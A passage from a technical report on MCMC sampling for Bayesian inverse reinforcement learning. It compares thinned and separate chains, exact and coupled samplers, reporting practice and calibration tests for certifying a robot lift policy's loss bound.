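Separate chains also help when the chain mixes slowly. In the earlier example, where the two peaks have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one thinned chain needs a spacing of about 8,500 steps, or 2.4 million steps in total. Separate chains started on the larger peak need about 2,300 steps each to come within 0.01 of the posterior, or about 660,000 steps in total. If the engineers stop these chains much too early, the violation probability can exceed the certified 5% by up to ten percentage points, which is the probability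 of the smaller peak.

### Running many short chains

Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nested R̂* that graphics processors can now run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one. If all 286 chains in the separate-chains procedure ran at once, the procedure would take only about as long as 44 steps of one chain. ValueWalk is probably easier to run this way than PolicyWalk, because it replaces planning with arithmetic that is the same for every chain.

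More chains do not make up for a short burn-in because, as Margossian and colleagues note, averaging over chains leaves the bias from their starting points unchanged. They also note that samplers can often shorten the burn-in by pooling information between chains to tune their step sizes. For a certificate, the engineers should do this tuning in a preliminary run and then fix the settings, because chains that tune each other are not independent.

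The standard R̂ diagnostic doesn't work well with short chains. Once the chains have converged, R̂ is about √(1 + 1/S), where S is the effective sample size of a single chain. With one effective draw per chain, R̂ is about 1.4 no matter how long the burn-in was. Getting it below 1.01 takes an effective sample size of about 50 per chain. For the refresh chain, that means about 950 steps after burn-in, or about 272,000 steps across 286 chains.

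Nested R̂ solves this by starting several chains from the same point and treating them as one "superchain". It then compares the averages of different superchains. Random variation between the averages shrinks as each superchain gets more members, but a difference caused by the starting points does not. The engineers can therefore detect a burn-in that is too short by adding chains instead of lengthening them. Margossian and colleagues found that the diagnostic fails for some combinations of posterior and starting distribution.

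Chains in the same superchain share a starting point, so their last draws are not independent if that point was random. The engineers should use one batch of chains to check the burn-in and a new batch for the certificate, with each chain in the new batch having its own starting point.

### Testing a finished policy on fresh draws

1. Choose a policy from any draws, by any method.
2. Start a new chain independently and run it until its distribution is close to the posterior.
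3. Compute the policy's loss under each of the next 589 draws and report the largest as the loss bound.

The policy is fixed before the test begins, so the miss bound for correlated draws applies. After a burn-in of 44 steps, the remaining error from the chain's starting point uses up to 0.01 of δ, which raises the required number of draws from 589 to 633. The total is 677 steps, plus any the engineers used to choose the policy.

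The draws used for planning can be correlated or even come from the wrong distribution. A variational approximation or BROIL's average-based objective is acceptable at this stage. A bad choice of method gives a policy with a high loss bound, but the bound is still valid.

The engineers can no longer report t∗, the planner's loss on its own scenarios. If they plan with about 2,900 consecutive draws, of which about 286 are fresh, and the problem has the maximum number of support scenarios, the largest loss in the test stays at or below t∗ only about 18% of the time. Planning with ten times as many draws increases this to about 83%, but also raises t∗ somewhat. A hospital that needs a loss below 0.3 should therefore plan for a lower figure.

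If the test gives a bound above 0.3, the engineers can choose another policy, but they need new draws to test it. They also have to divide δ among the tests. If they instead test 20 policies at δ = 0.05 each, and every policy has a violation probability just above 5%, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

The engineers can share δ by allowing 0.025 for the first test and halving the allowance for each later one. The sum never exceeds 0.05, so they don't have to decide in advance how many tests to run. On the refresh chain, the first test needs 727 stationary draws, and each later one needs about 138 more than the one before. If the engineers have five candidates from the start, they can test all five on the same run with δ = 0.01 each, which takes 910 draws.

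Trinh and colleagues face a different form of the same problem, because their robot recomputes its loss bound, with a preset δ, after each new demonstration. A robot that stops as soon as the bound is low enough is running a series of tests, any of which could give a bound that is too low. In general, ten checks at δ = 0.05 guarantee only that the chance of at least one such error is no more than 50%.

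### Comparing the procedures

All the versions in this table meet ε = δ = 0.05 with burn-in included. The last column shows what the engineers could still claim if the chain repeated its previous draw with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9.

| Procedure | Draws used | Steps | Claim if ρ is really 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thinned chain | 294 | 28,800 | None |
| Separate chains, last draw kept | 358 | 15,800 | Violation probability at most 14.5%, with 95% confidence |
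| Separate chains, 200 draws kept from each | 19 sets of 200 | 4,600 | Violation probability at most about 12%, with 95% confidence |
| Fresh test | 633 | 677, plus planning | Violation probability at most 5%, with 70% confidence |

The fresh test takes by far the least computation and is the natural choice if the engineers can accept a bound they don't know until the test is over. If they need a certificate for t∗ itself, separate chains take less computation than thinning and degrade less when the assumed mixing rate is too optimistic. Thinning is the best choice mainly when each new chain would need a very long burn-in and the engineers already have one long run.

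### Rejection sampling

Some methods draw exact samples from the posterior, so they don't need an assumed mixing rate. The simplest is rejection sampling. It requires a distribution that is easy to sample and a constant large enough that the distribution's density times the constant is at least the unnormalised posterior everywhere (Murray, 2004, *Note on Rejection sampling and exact sampling with the Metropolised Independence Sampler*).

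The likelihood of the demonstrations under a given reward is a product of probabilities, so it is never above 1 and can be used as an acceptance probability. The engineers can draw rewards from the prior and accept each one with probability equal to its likelihood. The accepted rewards are independent draws from the posterior.

For the toy robot with β = 1 and three slow lifts, this procedure accepts about 23% of proposals. Dividing the likelihood by its largest possible value, which occurs at m = 0, raises the rate to 35%. At that rate, the 93 draws needed when the robot can mix its two lifts take about 270 proposals.

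The method becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the ratio between the two densities often grows exponentially with the dimension. If there are three features and the data narrow each weight to a tenth of its prior range, the method accepts about one proposal in 1,000, so the 153 draws needed take about 150,000 proposals. With eight features and the same narrowing, the 286 draws needed would take about 29 billion proposals.

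A finite list of candidate rewards is another exact option. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) computes the posterior probability of each weight vector on such a list instead of running a chain. The engineers can then find a policy's violation probability, without needing a δ, by adding up the probabilities of the rewards under which its bound is violated. But the result covers only the rewards on the list, and a grid with ten values for each of eight weights has 100 million entries.

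### Coupling from the past

Propp and Wilson (1996), in *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics*, introduced a way to get exact draws from a Markov chain. A chain that had been running forever would by now follow the posterior exactly. Their method, coupling from the past, finds out where such a chain would be without running it forever:

1. Pick a time M steps in the past and start a chain from every possible reward.
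2. Move all the chains forward to the present with the same random numbers, so that chains that meet stay together.
3. If they have all merged, the common reward is an exact draw from the posterior.
4. If not, start further back and reuse the same random numbers for the steps already simulated.

Running forward from the present until the chains merge would give the wrong distribution. For example, the earlier chain has two rewards, A and B, with A twice as probable as B. From B it always moves to A, and from A it moves to B half the time. With shared random numbers, half of the steps take both chains to A, and the other half make them swap places. The chains can merge only at A, so the forward method would return A every time. Coupling from the past instead goes back to the most recent merging step and follows the swaps after it. It returns A if the number of swaps is even, which has the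 correct probability of ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔.

In the toy robot's problem, the engineers don't have to follow every starting point. The chain moves up or down a line, and they can assign the random numbers so that chains never cross. Once the chains from m = 0 and m = 1 have merged, all the others have merged too. With eight weights, the starting points have no such obvious ordering.

*Exact Sampling from a Continuous State Space* (Murdoch and Green, 1998) deals with the further problem that chains in a continuous space can come very close without ever meeting. One of its solutions needs a fixed probability p that a step ignores the current position, and looks back 1/p steps on average. The refresh chain has p = 0.1, so 286 exact draws would take about 2,860 steps. But a refresh is already an exact draw from the posterior, so this chain makes the method look much easier than it is. Murdoch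 and Green say that in many applications the only p they can prove is zero.

For a chain whose proposals don't depend on its current position, Murray shows that coupling from the past takes as many steps on average as rejection sampling, so rejection sampling is preferable because it is simpler. Coupling from the past also doesn't speed up a chain that mixes slowly. For the hoist posterior with β = 25, the chains from the two peaks would take tens of millions of steps to merge. The program would at least keep running until they merged, instead of returning a sample from one peak. Discarding the runs that take too long would bias the draws.

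*Perfect simulation using dominated coupling from the past* (2010) warned that exact sampling needed much more work before it would be generally applicable. *IID Sampling from Intractable Distributions* (2021) proposes a more general method, which divides the space into an ellipsoid and a series of rings around it, picks one of these regions according to its probability, and draws an exact sample within it. *Perfect simulation for sample-based inference* describes perfect tempering, an exact method for problems where rejection sampling is too slow, though it is less efficient than the ordinary Markov chains it is built on.

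### Coupled chains that measure the distance to the posterior

The separate-chains procedure needs a bound on the distance between the chain's law after t steps and the posterior. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, estimate one by running pairs of chains. One chain starts L steps before the other. The program then moves them together, using proposals that coincide as often as possible and the same random number for both acceptance decisions. Each chain on its own still behaves like the ordinary sampler. If they meet when the leading chain has taken τ steps, then

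distance after t steps ≤ average of max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉)

The average is over repeated runs of the pair. For the refresh chain, the two copies meet at their first shared refresh. With a long lag, the bound is 0.9ᵗ, which equals the true distance when the posterior is continuous and the starting point is fixed. With a lag of L = 1, the bound is ten times as large, so the engineers would run each chain for 66 steps instead of 44.

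The engineers have to estimate this average, and a rare late meeting can change the estimate a lot. Biswas and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a distribution with two equal peaks. With a lag of 1, all 1,000 pairs of chains met quickly on the nearer peak, which made the chain appear to converge fast. At least one chain reached the other peak before meeting its partner only when they used 5,000 or more pairs. With a lag of 18,000, the estimates were about the same for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs.

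A long lag helps because the leading chain has time to change peaks before the other chain starts. In the example with peaks of 0.9 and 0.1, a leading chain with a lag of 10,000 steps has about a 10% chance of being on the smaller peak when the other chain starts on the larger one. With 29 pairs, the chance that at least one reveals the smaller peak is about 95%. But if the chain left the larger peak only once in ten million steps, 29 pairs would almost certainly miss the smaller one.

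Total variation is also strict, since two distributions can be at the maximum distance even if their draws are only 0.001 apart. The pairs can also bound the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that draws from one distribution have to move to become draws from the other. This bound could be used with a lemma that Shukla and colleagues wrote for scenarios whose distribution drifts over time. If the planner requires an acceptable loss under every reward within a distance r of each scenario, the violation probability rises by at most the Wasserstein distance divided by r. With a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is one percentage point. Their main theorem for convex problems seems to contain a misprint, because the printed bound is above 1 even when the distribution doesn't drift.

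Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, use pairs with a lag of 1 to remove the bias from an average. For a quantity h, they take its value at step k of the leading chain X and add a correction from the other chain, Y:

h(X_k) + Σ [h(X_t) − h(Y_t₋₁)], summed over t = k+1, …, τ−1

The sum replaces all the changes that would occur if the chain ran forever. It stops when the chains meet because every later term is zero. With k = 44 on the refresh chain, 99% of runs have no correction, and the estimate in those runs is h at the last draw of a separate chain.

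If h is the violation indicator of a fixed policy, the average over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of the policy's violation probability. But Jacob and colleagues justify their confidence intervals only for a large number of pairs, so the estimate is not a certificate. The weighted draws can't serve as scenarios either, because some of the weights are negative and a constraint can't be imposed a negative number of times. Negative weights also complicate quantile estimation, and Jacob and colleagues leave confidence intervals for quantiles to future work.

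### What researchers have tried on rewards

Most published work on reward posteriors uses ordinary chains, either Metropolis samplers or Hamiltonian ones like those of Bajgar and colleagues. Researchers have also tried finite lists of rewards and weighted draws from the prior. Coupled and exact samplers seem to be rare or unused in this field. Biswas and colleagues and Jacob and colleagues tested theirs on other problems, such as models of magnetism and variable selection in regression. The overview *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) also cites work on evolutionary trees.

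The method in *Couplings for Multinomial Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) is probably the closest to existing reward samplers, since ValueWalk is a Hamiltonian sampler. Margossian and colleagues caution that an earlier coupling for Hamiltonian samplers makes chains meet quickly only on well-conditioned problems, where no direction is much narrower than the others. Reward posteriors with flat directions are not well-conditioned.

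### What a report should state

Papers often report too little about their sampling settings for a reader to judge a bound. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports its sampler, 100 warm-up steps and 200 draws, generally thinned to 50. The paper uses the draws to choose which demonstration to ask for next, and they may be enough for that. They couldn't support a certificate at ε = δ = 0.05, because even 50 independent draws are fewer than the 59 needed for a fixed policy.

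Other fields have better examples. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) accepts a run only if four chains started from the prior, after a burn-in of 20%, have an R̂ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400 for every parameter. *Using a Bayesian-Inference Approach to Calibrating Models for Simulation in Robotics* (2023) starts eight chains from random points and includes tail effective sample sizes. A report on a reward certificate needs the same information for the policy's loss, along with several items specific to the certificate:

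| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sampler | Proposal rule, step size, accuracy of the planning step, and when tuning stopped |
| Run length | Steps per chain, burn-in, and whether the stated number of draws is before or after thinning |
| Spacing | Steps between kept draws, and the amount this adds to δ |
| Chains | How many, how the engineers chose the starting points, and whether the chains shared any tuning |
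| Diagnostics | R̂ for every weight and for the policy's loss, checked before effective sample size |
| Tail effective sample size | The value for the policy's loss, at the quantile that matches ε |
| Use of draws | Whether the policy and its test shared draws, how many policies the engineers tested, and the δ for each |
| Mixing rate | The assumed spectral gap or distance to the posterior, and the evidence for it |

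The engineers should give the most space to the mixing rate, because it is usually the least supported assumption. They should also report the result for a chain that mixes more slowly. For example, with 589 stationary draws they can certify a fixed policy with 95% confidence if the spectral gap is 0.1, but with only 78% confidence if it is 0.05.

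## Testing the bounds against known rewards

Researchers can test a bound in simulation by choosing the true reward, generating demonstrations from it, and checking whether the bound covers the true loss. Outside simulation, the true loss depends on an unknown reward function, so even a full report of sampler settings cannot show whether a bound was correct. Brown and Niekum ran this kind of test, as did Trinh and colleagues, and their bounds nearly always held. However, such tests can miss large sampling errors.

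### Results with simulated demonstrators

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds in which each cell had one of eight features. For each world they drew the true weights at random, computed the optimal policy, and recorded 100-step demonstrations. They then calculated 95% confidence bounds on the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles of the loss. The policy they tested came from Abbeel and Ng's Projection algorithm, which is designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts. They compared their bounds with an older one by Syed and Schapire (2008).

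| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 0.937 | 0.253 | 0.133 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 quantile | 1.143 | 0.294 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is the share of trials in which the bound was above the true loss. Rewards in these worlds lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can have a loss above 20. The older bound exceeds 20 with nine demonstrations or fewer, so it is uninformative there. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.937, but it does not depend on a prior or an assumed β.

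Brown and Niekum also tested deliberately bad policies, made by changing the optimal action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, accuracy fell for every sampled bound except the one on the 0.99 quantile, but after nine demonstrations accuracy stayed above 95% even for the worst policies.

Their driving experiment had no true reward, so they checked whether the bounds ranked three policies correctly after one demonstration of safe driving. The bounds were 0.85 for a safe policy, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. The ranking was correct, but it does not show whether any bound was high enough.

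Trinh and colleagues divide the loss by the loss of a random policy, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. On 5 × 5 grids with four features, their bounds were above the true loss in almost every trial and came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. They then tested the robot's rule of stopping once its bound falls below a threshold, in four simulated domains: a grid world, driving, landing a spacecraft, and steering a robot around lava. Their measure of success was the F1 score:

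F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

A true positive (TP) means the robot stops and its true loss is within the threshold. A false positive (FP) means it stops too early, and a false negative (FN) means it keeps asking although its policy is already good enough. In the grid world and driving domains, F1 was near 1.00 at every threshold. With a different stopping rule, based on improvement over an existing policy, F1 was between 0.95 and 1.00 in these two domains and 0.99 in the other two.

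These scores are good evidence that the robot stopped at a sensible time, but F1 does not test the bound. If the threshold is 0.3, the bound is 0.05 and the true loss is 0.2, the loss is four times the bound, yet stopping still counts as a success because the loss is below the threshold. Trinh and colleagues also tried a baseline that computes no bound and stops when the learned policy reproduces a held-out set of demonstrations. Its F1 scores were not significantly different, though it needed more demonstrations.

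In their user study, 11 people taught a robot in the grid world and driving domains. Participants rated the policies learned with the bound 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the held-out baseline in both domains, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The robot needed demonstrations in 22% and 25% of the states with the bound, compared with 64% and 60% with the held-out baseline. The participants worked from explicit reward functions, so the team could have calculated the bound's accuracy but reported only ratings and numbers of demonstrations.

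### What accuracy can detect

Suppose the true reward is a random draw from the posterior and the engineers have 495 independent samples. The true loss is then equally likely to fall in any of the 496 positions among the sorted sample losses. Brown and Niekum's formula selects the 478th smallest loss as the bound. The true loss is below it with probability 478/496, so the engineers should expect the bound to hold in about 96.4% of tests.

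The same calculation for correlated draws gives almost the same accuracy. Suppose the 495 kept draws behave like a refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, so that their effective sample size is only 26:

| Samples | Expected accuracy | Chance that the bound reaches the true 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 495 independent | 96.4% | 94% |
| 495 from the refresh chain | 94.7% | 56% |
| 50,000 independent | 95.2% | 95% |

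The correlated sample fails the certificate because its bound is too low 44% of the time instead of about 5%. But accuracy depends only on the average violation probability. With few effective draws, the bound is sometimes far too low and sometimes far too high, and these errors largely cancel in the average.

With 200 trials, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The first two rows differ by only 1.7 points, so telling them apart reliably would take about 900 trials. Accuracy can also fall as sampling improves, because the bound needs a smaller safety margin. With 50,000 independent draws, it covers the true loss slightly less often than with 495.

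Accuracy is also an average over worlds with different posteriors. Suppose that in one world out of ten, the chain misses a peak that holds 10% of the posterior probability, and the policy exceeds its bound everywhere on that peak. Accuracy in those worlds would fall from 96.4% to about 87%, but overall accuracy would fall by only one point, or two extra failures in 200 trials. A hospital with that kind of posterior would learn nothing about its own problem from the average.

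A bound can hold for reasons unrelated to sampling. Brown and Niekum's simplest baseline is the largest difference between the feature counts of the demonstrations and those of the policy. It uses no likelihoods or sampled rewards, yet it was above the true loss in every trial of their main experiment. When they tested a policy that was optimal under the true reward, every method necessarily had perfect accuracy, because the true loss was zero and none of the bounds can be negative.

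### When the posterior is wrong

A bound can also fail when the sampler works correctly but the posterior is wrong. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. When they assumed β = 50, the bound was often below the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than those from the feature-count baseline.

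A high β leads the program to treat mistakes as deliberate choices. In the toy robot problem, suppose a nurse with m = 0.7 would normally choose the fast lift but picks the slow one by accident. The engineers record only this lift. The slow lift's true loss is 0.51, above the limit of 0.3. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that its loss exceeds the limit is about 20% if the engineers set β to 1, 2% at β = 5, and three in a billion at β = 50.

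At ε = 0.05, the slow lift should therefore pass under either of the higher values. Running the chain longer or spacing the draws further apart would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely. The engineers need a better model of the nurse, which they could build, for instance, by measuring how often she makes mistakes in a separate session.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ran a related test that paired each of four true values of β for the demonstrator with each of the same four as the assumed value. Underestimating β was generally safer than overestimating it. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than it was. But the test measured the probability the learner gave to the best action, not whether a loss bound held, and it used a variational approximation instead of a Markov chain.

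Trinh and colleagues found that their stopping decisions remained reliable with some noise in simulated demonstrations. Identification accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and the rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until around 20% were. Participants in their user study made suboptimal choices in 14% of grid-world demonstrations and 8% of driving demonstrations. Both rates are below these thresholds, although people's mistakes may be less random than a simulated demonstrator's.

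The experiments provide less evidence about how the prior affects the bound. Brown and Niekum drew their true rewards from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior, and left other priors to future work. If the prior gives very low probability to the region containing the nurses' true weights, the bound can fail more often than it did in these tests.

Missing features are harder to correct. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features. If the nurses also care about supporting the patient's head and the robot has no feature for it, no sampled reward can represent that concern. The certificate would then not protect against a lift that leaves the head unsupported.

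### Repeating the chain on one posterior

The engineers can test the sampler without knowing the true reward. They keep the demonstrations and the policy fixed, run the sampler many times with different starting points and random seeds, and calculate a bound from each run. Pooling all the runs gives a much more precise estimate of the quantile that each bound is supposed to reach.

In 200 runs, about 12 bounds should fall below the true quantile if each run uses 495 independent draws, but about 89 would with the correlated draws in the table above. That difference would be obvious, whereas we could barely detect the problem through accuracy with the same number of runs. The test also applies to the hospital's own posterior, rather than an average over simulated ones. But, like R̂, it can't detect a peak that all the chains miss.

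### Exact enumeration on a small problem

In a small problem, the engineers can calculate the posterior exactly on a grid and use it as the reference. The toy robot has only one free number, m, so a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 101 reward functions. The engineers can sum over these functions to get the policy's exact violation probability, then compare it with the share of violations in the chain.

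They can also write down the chain's 101 × 101 transition matrix and compute its spectral gap. Deleting the rows and columns for the violating rewards leaves the matrix of moves within the safe set. Multiplying by it repeatedly gives the exact probability that a run of any length misses every violation, without simulation.

With three non-negative weights that add up to 1, the same spacing gives 5,151 reward functions, which is still manageable. With eight weights it gives about 26 billion, each of which requires solving a planning problem. Enumeration on small problems can reveal mistakes in the code and show how a sampler behaves on a distribution of known shape, but the sampler may mix at a very different rate in the full problem.

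### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that works without an exact posterior. Applied to a reward sampler, it goes as follows:

1. Draw a true reward from the prior.
2. Generate demonstrations from it with the softmax model, using the same β as the sampler.
3. Run the sampler on these demonstrations and keep L rewards.
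4. Compute a policy's loss under the true reward and under each kept reward, and count how many of the L losses are below the true one.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the sampler works and its draws are independent, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L, because the true reward and the sampled rewards have the same distribution given the demonstrations. The policy can depend on the demonstrations, but the engineers should not compute it from the same L rewards. They also need to break ties at random, since a good policy has a loss of exactly zero under many rewards.

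The shape of the histogram indicates what is wrong. Counts pile up at both ends if the sampled distributions are too narrow, and in the middle if they are too wide. A slope means the sampled losses are generally too high or too low. Correlated draws produce spikes at 0 and L because they cluster, and the true loss is more likely to lie outside the cluster. With 495 independent draws, the true loss should be above all of them in about two out of 1,000 simulations. With the refresh chain at ρ = 0.9, this happens in about 20 out of 1,000.

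Talts and colleagues recommend thinning the chain according to its effective sample size to remove these spikes, which makes other errors easier to see. Engineers testing a certificate should also run the test with the spacing between draws that they actually use, because any spikes in that test show that the kept draws are too correlated to count as independent.

Repeating the simulation with many true rewards is essential. Talts and colleagues give an example with one unknown number μ, whose prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement with an error variance of 1. Suppose the true μ is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth is about 1.5 standard deviations away. A program that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 gives a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts the truth only half a standard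 deviation away. Judged by this one case, the faulty program looks better. (The standard deviations printed in the paper are slightly off, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

In the paper's experiments, the method showed that automatic variational inference was strongly biased on a simple linear regression, and that a Hamiltonian sampler gave biased draws for a model with an awkwardly shaped posterior. ValueWalk is also a Hamiltonian sampler and should be checked the same way.

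Calibration can also measure the effect of a wrong model. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) points out that the counts are no longer uniform when the simulated data come from a different model than the one the sampler assumes. The engineers can run the test twice, once with softmax demonstrations and once with a demonstrator who makes random mistakes. If the first histogram is flat and the second is not, the problem probably comes from the likelihood.

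A flat histogram does not guarantee a correct posterior, as *EFTofLSS meets simulation-based inference* (2023) stresses. The test averages over demonstrations simulated from the prior, and the nurses' actual demonstrations might produce a posterior that is harder to sample. The test also requires a lot of computation. At the speeds that Bajgar and colleagues measured on a 144-state grid, running 1,000 simulations one after another, with 100 effective draws each, would take about 21 hours with ValueWalk and more than nine months with PolicyWalk.

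### Calibration results for reward posteriors

Bajgar and colleagues prove that ValueWalk's reward draws satisfy detailed balance, so the correct posterior is a long-run distribution of the sampler. The proof does not cover programming errors or show how fast the chain mixes.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides more direct evidence by checking whether the true reward of each grid-world cell fell inside a 90% posterior interval. The experiment used 100 random 8 × 8 grid worlds with five demonstrations of up to five steps each, and the samplers assumed the same β = 2 that had generated the demonstrations. ValueWalk's intervals contained the true reward 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.1% for QVIRL, the paper's own method, and only 52.1% for AVRIL.

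ValueWalk's result is about three standard errors below 90%, but this may not be a sampling error. The experiment made the highest-reward cells terminal (episodes ended there), and the prior did not account for this. Even perfect draws could therefore miss the 90% target slightly.

The test also checked the rewards of individual cells rather than a policy's loss, and it used only one interval width. The paper reports returns for whole policies too. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible, the policy chosen using ValueWalk's average reward scored 75 under the true reward, but ValueWalk's posterior predicted 112. Part of this gap may come from the scale, which depends on the true reward in each world. Ranking the policy's true loss among its sampled losses would avoid that problem and test the quantity that a certificate uses.
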